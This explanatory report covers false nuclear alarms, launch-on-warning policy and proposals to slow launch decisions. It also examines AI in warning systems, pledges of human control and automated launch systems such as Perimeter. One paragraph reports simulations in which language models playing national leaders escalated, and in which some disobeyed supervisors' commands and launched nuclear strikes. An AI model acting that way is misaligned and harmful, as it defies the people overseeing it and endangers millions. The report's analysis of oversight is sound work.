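Nobody in these studies could kill anyone or lose a command. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course grade. Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A president who believed that millions would die might hesitate more than a student wearing a headset, or might be too frightened to think of waiting.

Real officers also work within a chain of command, and the errors on the *Vincennes* grew as people passed reports to one another. A cadet judging a picture by himself or herself cannot make that kind of mistake. The experiment also measured only one form of automation bias, following a machine's wrong advice. It could not measure how often people miss an attack because a machine gives no warning. Unlike the cadets, a president could not look at the evidence to check the machine's answer.

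Few senior leaders have taken part in research of this kind. Weiner and Kütt showed the simulation to more than 30 senior congressional staff in January 2022, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*, but as a demonstration, not as research. The International Crisis War Game, a study of how cyberattacks on nuclear command systems might affect the risk of nuclear war, has participants who are more like senior leaders. Experts in nuclear and cyber policy play members of a national security cabinet for three hours, and the researchers vary the scenario between groups, according to *Wargames as Data* (2023). But the countries are fictional and no opposing team responds to what the players do, so they hardly feel the consequences of their choices. The game also lasts much longer than a missile's flight.

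Little other research fills these gaps. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 studies published since the end of the Cold War that fit its criteria. Much of this work was occasional and scattered, and the researchers were not yet a coherent community. Findings from a single simulation or a single class of cadets therefore need repeating before anyone relies on the exact percentages.

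### What separated the good judgments from the bad

The officers who rejected NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980 had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computers. This is probably the most important difference from the *Vincennes*, where a dozen people could repeat that the plane was an F-14 without adding any evidence, because they had all heard it from the same source. A few crew members could have checked the altitude on their own consoles and seen that the plane was climbing, but independent evidence is useful only if someone is assigned to look at it and can get the captain's attention.

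Petrov doesn't fit this explanation well, because he had almost no independent evidence in 1983 and was still right. He relied on his experience with the software and his beliefs about how an American attack would look. Rogers's crew also relied on beliefs about how an attack would look, but they were wrong.

The crew reasonably expected an attack, since an approaching aircraft was more likely to be hostile while gunboats were firing at the ship. But they mistakenly counted this expectation twice. It properly raised their estimate of the odds before they looked at the data, but it also changed how they read the data, and they treated that reading as fresh evidence. Petrov also had reason to expect an attack, but this seems to have affected his reading less, perhaps because he was not under fire.

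Training has helped in some cases and done harm in others. Petrov knew how his system could fail, and the cadets, for whatever reason, were harder to mislead than other people their age. The crew of the *Vincennes* had trained intensively to defend the ship against air attack, which may have made an attack the easiest explanation to believe. Knowing how a machine fails is probably more useful against a false alarm than practice in responding to real attacks. American presidents may have neither that knowledge nor that practice. Weiner and Kütt's team found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill, though Karbler, the retired general, thought that Reagan had been in one.

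People also judge differently depending on the consequences they would face for calling an alarm false. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that people usually blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, which ought to favor holding fire. Military officers often face the opposite incentive. The *Stark*'s captain lost his career for not shooting, while Rogers kept his command after killing 290 people. The Russian general who passed the warning on in 1995 was avoiding the same kind of blame. Weiner and Kütt built this pressure into their simulation. As Borger hesitated over the three strikes, an aide asked how he could face the country if he failed to respond.

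## Proposals to give leaders more time

Leaders cannot slow an incoming missile, so proposals to give them more time change other parts of the process. A president could wait until the warheads land to decide whether to retaliate. Engineers could make a quick launch physically impossible, or the country could give up the missiles that must be launched quickly. Other proposals would bring a second official into the decision or make false alarms easier to explain. American officials have debated most of these ideas for decades but adopted few of them, and American law has forbidden two since December 2025.

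### Steps that can be undone

One old idea is to match the response to the quality of the evidence. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the United States should fire "irrecallable" missiles on a warning. According to the National Security Archive, they thought it "essential" not to launch missiles on a false warning, and saw the ability to call bombers back as an important advantage.

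Sending up bombers does little harm if the alarm is false, so even a weak warning can justify it, while firing a missile requires near certainty. Bombers need about eight hours to get near their targets, so a president who sent them up would have most of that time to find out whether the attack was real.

Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD-13, used this distinction. It ruled out an "irrevocable" reliance on launch on warning and required the country to be ready to "launch our recallable bomber forces" on a warning that a Soviet nuclear attack had begun. The Archive reads this as apparently forbidding the launch of ICBMs, but not bombers, on warning. But the war plan kept its option to fire missiles on warning, so the directive established a preference for launching bombers without removing the missile option.

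The distinction is less useful now. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in 1991, and in peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons. Crews could not load them in the 30 minutes a missile takes to arrive, so in a surprise attack a president can only fire missiles or wait. Putting armed bombers back on alert would restore the option of launching them, but it would strain crews and aircraft and might alarm an opponent.

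### Deciding after the warheads land

The simplest proposal is to remove launch on warning from the war plans. The president would wait for nuclear explosions before ordering retaliation. The decision could then take hours or days instead of two to twelve minutes, provided the leadership and its communications survived. If the attack was real, the country would lose many of its silo missiles.

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, argued in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) that every nuclear-armed state should rule out using nuclear weapons before it has confirmed a nuclear explosion on its soil. Kimball thinks the United States and Russia can wait for confirmation because much of their forces would survive even a massive attack.

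Odom, who wanted the option removed from the American plan in 1979, also objected on technical grounds. If the president launched the Minutemen on warning and ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first strike would destroy many of the warheads arriving in the second. Planners call this "fratricide". In a memo, Odom asked Brzezinski to have the defense secretary cancel the option, but the Archive thinks Brzezinski probably never passed the memo on.

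President Obama came closer to acting on the idea. The White House's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Strategy of the United States* (2013) called a surprise attack that could disarm the country "exceedingly remote" and directed the Pentagon to "examine and reduce" the role of launch under attack in its planning, while keeping the capability. The Pentagon's report was weaker and mentioned only examining "further options to reduce" that role, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. Even this drew criticism from the right. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* described the change as "supposedly justified" by the low chance of a surprise attack.

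George W. Bush warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of an accidental or unauthorized launch. Neither he nor Obama changed the posture in office. The Archive suggests they may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, has proposed a compromise called "decide under attack", which Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Prove It Before You Use It*. After a warning of an attack, the president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the alarm proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry out the order.

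If the president gave such an order 20 minutes into a 30-minute missile flight, to take effect at minute 45, there would be 25 minutes to cancel it, including 15 after the first warheads should have landed. If nothing had exploded by then, there was almost certainly no attack. The president would also have less reason to fear that waiting would make it impossible to respond.

With a delayed launch order, the forces would fire unless someone cancelled it. Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker could fake a warning on several systems at once, wait for the order and then cut the president's communications. They reply that other ways of sending a cancellation would survive, since no warheads would have hit anything. That is probably true of most communications failures, but relying on it is risky because a failure to cancel would mean nuclear war. Under the Russian procedure that Podvig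 describes, the early command only makes a launch possible, so if communications failed after a false alarm, the missiles would most likely stay in their silos.

### The case for keeping the option

The main argument for launch on warning is still the one Harold Brown made in 1970, that an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has little reason to attack. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, also thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence. In the mid-1970s the Air Force wanted to demonstrate the capability by firing a test Minuteman in response to a satellite's warning. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy defense secretary, canceled the plan, perhaps because it was too controversial.

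In 1975, RAND's analysts wanted the country to have the equipment to launch on warning, so that no enemy "would dare assume" the missiles could not escape an attack. But they advised against announcing the policy, because they expected people to oppose it as dangerous and didn't think the ICBMs were important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment". This may be the most honest version of the deterrence argument, because the analysts conceded that the option is useful mainly while nobody uses it.

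Supporters also argue that a president who has the option does not have to use it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts see nothing inherently dangerous in the option, since the president can wait for more information and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Huessy, a defense consultant who supports the ICBMs, makes a similar case in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, citing the two-sensor rule and writing that American forces "are postured so we can always wait".

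If that is right, the country would lose little by giving up the option. Keeping it would still leave an attacker unsure what the president will do, but that uncertainty can't add much to deterrence while submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles also survived a first strike. According to an analysis they quote, the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack, because many Russian silos would be empty.

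Submarines that survive an attack still need an order to fire, and the Pentagon's 1981 study warned that an attack could cut off the leadership within minutes. A president who feared this might feel pressed to decide early even with no silo missiles at risk. "Decide under attack" addresses this fear more directly than a promise to wait.

Several officials who accepted that the option of launching on warning had some deterrent value still thought it too dangerous. At arms control talks in 1970, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that new warning systems would let governments launch the missiles in their silos before an enemy strike landed. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, asked whether governments should plan to launch on the basis of "the possibly fallible reading of signals". Smith accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American plans might deter an attack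 and even help in the negotiations, but thought the risks were greater. Nitze, who was on the same delegation, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but admitted that vulnerable silos might force the United States to adopt it.

Fred Iklé, who headed the American arms control agency, called launch on warning "accident prone" at a White House meeting in December 1975. Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without the president's authority. This answered a different objection, since such arrangements would stop an officer from launching alone but not a president who believed a false alarm.

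The 1978 Pentagon study that criticized forcing a president to decide in minutes also raised a constitutional problem. If officers lost contact with the president, they would need to pass the authority to decide very quickly to a surviving successor who knew the warning systems well. Most presidents have barely practiced the procedure, so their successors seem unlikely to be ready.

Critics outside government doubt that a president could treat launch on warning as just one choice among several. Falcone and colleagues argue that its "mere availability" puts pressure on the president, who would face the consequences of indecision if the attack was real. Their argument fits Blair's account of officers "jamming" the president, and it is the critics' best reply. Supporters are right that a president is allowed to wait, but that matters less than how a frightened president behaves when a general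 is stressing how little time is left.

### Taking missiles off high alert

A war plan can change overnight, and launch crews might still be able to fire within minutes. De-alerting, which adds a physical step before launch, is harder to reverse. For example, maintenance crews could open a safety switch in each silo. They would have to drive back to every silo to close the switches, which would probably take hours. Removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere would add days or weeks.

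When the first Minutemen entered their silos during the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that they were under "unusual safety conditions" and would take hours to launch. The Archive reports that crews could have launched them immediately. If a president could be wrong about the state of his own missiles, an opponent will want very good proof that the other side's are off alert. Inspectors could check warheads in storage more easily than they could check switches.

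De-alerting would also protect against unauthorized launches. Blair, quoted by Lewis, considered the existing safeguards inadequate and wrote that "serious deficiencies are routinely discovered". De-alerting would also reduce the risk from false alarms in calm periods, according to the model by Barrett and colleagues. But leaders could still launch in a crisis, which is when they would be most likely to put de-alerted missiles back on alert.

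The objection to de-alerting is most serious in a crisis. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review considered lower alert rates and rejected them because an enemy might attack before the missiles were ready again. If two countries had de-alerted and one sent crews to its silos in a crisis, the other would see the trucks and send its own. Each might then fear that the other would finish first and strike, and leaders would again have little time to decide.

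The danger of a race to re-alert missiles depends on how much each side would gain by finishing first. If the United States de-alerted only its ICBMs and kept its submarines ready at sea, the submarines could still retaliate after an attack on partly re-alerted ICBMs. The objection to de-alerting is stronger for a country with few submarines on patrol, as Blair feared was true of Russia in the 1990s, and for proposals to de-alert everything at once.

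Some de-alerting happened in 1991, when Bush took the bombers off alert along with the ICBMs that the United States was due to retire under the START treaty. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar steps. The newer American missiles stayed on alert, and both Admiral Correll and Congress oppose changing that. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strategic Deterrence Legislative Summary*, the latest defense act bars the Pentagon from reducing the "responsiveness or alert status" of the ICBM force.

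### Retiring the silo missiles

William Perry, defense secretary under President Clinton, and his co-author Tom Collina have called for the United States to retire its ICBMs and cancel the Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the Minuteman. A president would then have no silo missiles to lose by waiting. The change would gain as much time as a promise to wait, but an opponent could see that the silos were empty, and a later president could not quickly reverse the decision.

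The drawback of eliminating the ICBMs is that an attacker would need far fewer warheads. Huessy counts 400 missiles and 45 launch control centers in the Minuteman force. Aiming two warheads at each would take 890 of the roughly 1,400 strategic warheads that Kimball estimated Russia had deployed in 2019. Without the silos, Russia could destroy the bomber bases, submarine ports and command centers with a small fraction of that number. Opponents of the ICBMs respond that missiles kept partly to absorb an attack also draw hundreds of nuclear explosions onto the United States. Relying on submarines would also be riskier if an enemy learned to find them.

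An act President Trump signed on December 18, 2025 requires the United States to keep at least 400 "operationally available" ICBMs indefinitely, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. Congress had previously renewed a similar minimum every year. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains that the minimum is now part of permanent law, so removing it would take a new act. The Air Force must also keep all 450 launch facilities, including 50 that hold no missile. The Federation thinks Congress wanted to protect the program while the new Sentinel missile runs late and over budget. The Air Force expects Sentinel to cost $141 billion in 2020 dollars.

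The Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy may reduce the strategic forces' role in destroying enemy weapons before they can be used, which could weaken one of the old reasons for firing quickly. A senior congressional staffer quoted by the Arms Control Association has criticized the plan as inconsistent with President Trump's position. The law on the number of ICBMs would apply whatever the review concluded.

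### Requiring a second official's consent

Involving a second official in a launch decision would address the common objection that no one person should be able to start a nuclear war, but it would use up time during a missile attack. If finding and briefing that official took three minutes, a six-minute window would shrink to three. The official might also be unreachable, as key advisers often were in the exercises Blair described. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said the present system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debate.

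Most bills in Congress on nuclear launches concern a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first. Their supporters accept that a president would have no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack, but argue that there would be time in less extreme circumstances. Members introduced a Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2021 and again in 2023, but neither became law. The issue returned in 2026 with the war in Iran. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned that the president's psychological traits might lead him to use nuclear weapons unwisely.

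These proposals would do little about false alarms, because a president who believed a false warning would also believe that the exception for an attack applied. A second official with separate access to the evidence could help, for instance by asking whether the radar data matched the satellite data. An official who had joined the same call and heard the same "high confidence" briefing would mostly repeat the president's mistake. The rule would be more useful alongside a promise to wait for explosions before retaliating, because then there would be time to consult.

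### Launch notices and shared warning data

Advance notice of a rocket launch can help officers dismiss the resulting alarm more quickly. It does not lengthen the decision window, but it might stop the alarm from reaching a leader at all. Better notice could have spared American officers the conference over Soviet training missiles in March 1980. In 1995 notice was given but never reached the radar crews. Notices would not have helped with the false alarms caused by clouds over Montana or the faulty chip at NORAD, which involved no rocket. A state planning an attack could also announce a test as cover, so officers would still have to track every missile.

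The United States and Russia still notify each other of launches, and 145 countries participate in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. It came down about 300 kilometers east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources cited in *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026). China told several countries in advance and restricted shipping and air traffic nearby.

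On August 11, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States and 40 other governments called on all countries to announce launches of long-range missiles and space rockets at least 24 hours ahead. They considered recent launch notice in the Pacific inadequate. Their statement, printed in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, is not binding. Russia's foreign ministry called the demand legally unsound and muddled, according to Russian state broadcaster RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry said it did not consider the demand addressed to Russia because Russia already exchanges such notices with the United States.

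Sharing warning data would go further. American and Russian officers could sit in the same room, review both countries' launch reports and ask each other about anything strange. The two governments agreed on this in 1998 and signed a plan in 2000 for a joint center in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a center might have identified the Norwegian rocket within a few minutes. In the worst case, though, a leader would be asking the suspected attacker for reassurance. Shared data would be more convincing about a launch by a third country, which neither side would have a reason to hide. Each military would also have to accept that the other might learn what its sensors can and cannot detect.

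New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and new negotiations have barely begun. On November 19 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

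Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. But China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Launch notices would be an easier place to start because they don't require any country to give up a weapon or take a missile off alert.

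## AI in nuclear warning and the promise of human control

No government has announced that it will let AI launch a nuclear weapon, and the United States, Britain, France and China have all made some public commitment to human control. But the United States is adding AI to the systems that interpret warnings and prepare advice, and those systems shape what a president believes before deciding. A president with six minutes to decide could have full authority to reject a machine's conclusion but no way to check it.

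### What machines do between the sensor and the launch

Computers have rated missile warnings for decades, as Petrov's did in 1983. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that American early-warning systems detect and track launches semi-automatically but rely on operators to interpret the information. Newer projects use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude.

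Data fusion, the next step, combines reports from different sensors into one picture. By September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, was planning software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The Pentagon also has a much larger program, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to how the program interprets incoming data, and lists connecting the program to nuclear command and communications as one of its five lines of effort. A summary that software wrote for a conventional battle could then become part of a nuclear warning.

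Outsiders can't easily tell how far AI already advises on nuclear decisions. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes two heads of Strategic Command. One said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage". The current head, Admiral Correll, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. *Stratcom Commander* (GovCIO Media & Research) reports that Correll said in August that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for tasks such as sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wanted its use to preserve human judgment. In these statements, neither commander named a system or said whether AI helps to judge missile warnings. Strategic Command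 does a lot of planning and intelligence work in peacetime, so "integral" could refer to work far removed from judging a warning.

The Soviet Union once used a computer program called VRYAN to assess how likely an American first strike was. In *Out of the Loop*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write that officials fed the program selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. Its biased assessments contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces raised their readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians dispute how dangerous the scare was, but a modern system that learned from one side's intelligence reports could easily become biased in the same way.

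Language models have also given alarming results in simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Developers have since released far more capable models, and no military has said it uses a language model in this role, so these results are weak evidence about current nuclear systems.

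### Perimeter, the Soviet precedent for automated launch

The closest known precedent for an automated launch is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active.

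Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the last decision to a person. Because it waited for an explosion, a satellite error like the one in September 1983 could not have triggered it alone. Perimeter may even have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, since Soviet leaders could expect retaliation even if they were killed. But with communications down, the official in the bunker would have had to rely on the system's output indicating that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were dead, and could have checked very little of it.

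Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own automated system for nuclear retaliation (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, 2026). They think hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave too little time to respond to a first strike. The United States already has submarines that would survive such a strike, so the proposal mainly addresses the fear that nobody would be left to give them an order. Nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI in nuclear systems, see a substantial risk in taking people out of the decision.

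### Whether automated threats are more believable

A government might also automate a launch to win a confrontation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare nuclear threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to believe because carrying them out would probably be suicidal, but a computer would carry them out anyway unless someone had programmed it to consider the consequences.

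Three survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. Members of the public saw one version each, while members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

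The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automatic.

| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for NATO acting anyway | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
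| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The second study was a harder test because it left out a sentence saying that the computer, or Putin, would make the final decision. Without that sentence, the effect on support was too uncertain to count as a finding.

The MPs' answers fit the prediction that automation makes people back down, but not the explanation that it does so by making the threat more believable. The MPs thought a nuclear strike equally likely in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control and so chose the safer course. Or the MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down. In a sample of 117, nine points is only about ten people.

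A leader could also get much of the effect without automation. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, 54 percent of the first sample supported military action after a vague Russian warning, 47 percent after an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control, and 42 percent after an automated one. Making the threat explicit therefore reduced support slightly more than automating it did.

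Real automated threats would probably be less convincing than the one in the survey. Foreign intelligence agencies would struggle to prove that the software was running and had no secret override, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat. They call automated launch systems extremely dangerous and do not recommend that any state adopt one. The system in their scenario would respond to a sensor report, so it is an automatic form of launch on warning. If the Soviet Union had connected such a system to its satellites in 1983, the false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds over Montana could have started a nuclear war.

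### What the pledges and laws promise

Governments have mostly promised not to automate the launch decision but have said less about the machines that inform it. The main commitments differ in wording.

| Commitment | Operative words | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Which actions are critical and what the person must be able to check |
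| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action | Whether approving a machine's summary counts as control |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Everything before the decision, including warning and advice |
| US defense act for fiscal year 2025, Section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | How machines may influence those decisions |

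"Informing" is the most important word in the table because it extends the first two pledges to the warning itself. Software alone should therefore not be able to warn a president that an attack is under way. But an officer who clicked "confirm" on every machine assessment would arguably satisfy both pledges.

The statement by President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, is narrower. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* says American officials worked for a couple of years to get it. Each government included the same sentence in its account of the meeting, which the speaker counts as a success but "wouldn't call" an agreement. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls it an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. That overstates the sentence, since a president could ask an AI system which strike to order and still control the decision.

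AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* discusses the American law and argues that governments are unlikely to delegate a launch. In 2023, members of both parties introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", but it did not become law.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no comparable pledge, and they do not list India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea among the states that have. Chatham House proposes extending the Biden-Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states, or having each make its own declaration if a joint one is too difficult. Leaders should find this fairly easy to accept because they rarely want to give up personal control over their most powerful weapons, but for the same reason it might change little about how they use AI.

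### Authority without the means to check

Suppose software combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and reports a 98 percent chance that an attack is under way. The president can reject this figure and can ask which sensors detected missiles, but officers who have seen only the combined result cannot answer.

In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the false attacks on their displays because they could compare them with data straight from the sensors. Fusion software could remove this check if it replaced the separate reports with a single assessment. It could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because both sensors' reports would pass through the same program.

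Even a very rare error in that program would matter. If the software wrongly turned one false alarm in 1,000 into an apparent match, a match would raise the assumed peacetime odds of 1 to 98,000 only to about 1 to 98, and about 99 percent of the program's peacetime confirmations would be false. Two independent sensors would raise the odds to 1 to 4.

A person who must approve the result may not catch the error. Automation bias makes people accept a machine's wrong advice, and in June 1980 officers kept following their checklists after recognizing a false alarm. The president would also have far less time than an analyst would need to trace how the software reached its conclusion.

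The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, and warns that AI could shorten decision times so much that people would need AI to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what the term means and cannot hold one another to account. The association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* says diplomats have paid less attention to this problem than to weapons that choose their own targets. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders warned at the Vatican in July 2026 that AI was rapidly eroding human control over nuclear decisions.

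Conventional war gives some idea of the danger. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyze intelligence and identify targets, which made targeting much faster. On February 28, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about using AI assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

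### How AI could prevent false alarms

Better software might also stop a false alarm before it reaches the president. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

These methods would probably have helped with some of the past false alarms. A program that looked for faults could have detected that NORAD was sending reports of missiles while its sensors showed none. Signature matching might have helped Petrov, because sunlight on clouds does not accelerate as a missile does. But the Norwegian rocket of 1995 resembled a Trident on Russian radars, so a program trained on Trident flights might also have identified it as one. The simulated attack of November 1979 was meant to look real, and software would have needed separate access to the sensors to identify it as false.

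If software halved the time needed to explain each alarm, the share still unexplained after five minutes in the model by Barrett and colleagues would fall from about 24 percent to about 6 percent. Doubling the time available would have the same effect. These figures depend on the model's assumed times.

Leaders would benefit only if the procedure gave them the minutes that software saved. Military planners could instead use the time to offer more options or demand an earlier decision. Kimball warns that the faster pace AI makes possible could endanger human oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them.

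Engineers also can't fully test such software, because they can try it on ordinary rocket launches but have no data from a nuclear attack. Chatham House considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to making AI safe for nuclear decisions. AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

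Experience might reduce these problems. In a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast episode, *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, one speaker could imagine AI in nuclear command being destabilizing at first, but less so once people understand how to use it. People have learned to use many technologies this way, but serious nuclear warnings are rare, so officers would get little practice with real ones, and a mistake while they were learning could be catastrophic.

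### When accurate information is not enough

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Paul Slovic, whose survey research on nuclear choices appeared earlier, and Herbert Lin, a specialist on technology and security, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. It could do so by adding to the pressure on leaders whose judgment is already unreliable, a problem that more accurate warnings would not solve.

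One weakness in human judgment is psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports experiments in which Americans considered ending a ground war with Iran by bombing a city. When respondents saw only one nuclear option, support fell just four points, from 31.6 percent for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to 27.6 percent for one that would kill two million. Showing both options together cut support for the larger strike to 5.1 percent but raised total support for using a nuclear weapon to 40 percent, an example of the decoy effect.

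The other weakness is limited attention. Saving troops or stopping an attack can dominate a leader's thinking, while famine and the collapse of health care after a nuclear war seem remote. AI could make this worse by producing warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI detects mobile missile launchers on the move and a worried official reads a threatening purpose into the movement. More accurate AI would not help in this example, because the detection was correct.

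Slovic and Lin have stronger evidence for the human weaknesses than for the effect of AI. Their surveys gave people accurate casualty figures and did not test what happens when AI overloads them with information. The results also suggest that presenting information differently could sometimes help, since most supporters of the larger strike abandoned it when they saw the two strikes together. They therefore call for institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their worst impulses, even when AI adds to the pressure to act.

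### Turning a pledge into something testable

The nuclear fail-safe review is the most developed proposal for such safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. The group wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI, including AI used in intelligence, cyber operations and other work outside the formal command system. Earlier reviews could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Those assumptions may not hold for AI, which commercial companies develop and change quickly. Many nuclear operators do not understand the most advanced models, whose developers generally do not understand nuclear operations.

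Reviewers could test "human control" by checking whether officers can still see each sensor's report separately from the machine's summary, and whether they have time to compare them. They could also insert unannounced errors into exercises and count how often officers catch them. A system would fail the review if officers routinely confirmed false reports of an attack, even if a person had authorized every step. Existing pledges do not require testing the people and the software together in this way.

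Such a review could reassure the government that ordered it, but would be less likely to convince an adversary. Fujimoto and Benz contrast verifying AI with verifying the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show whether a person truly controls a nuclear decision. Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could change it after they left.

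## Contests faster than people: stock markets and rival AI systems

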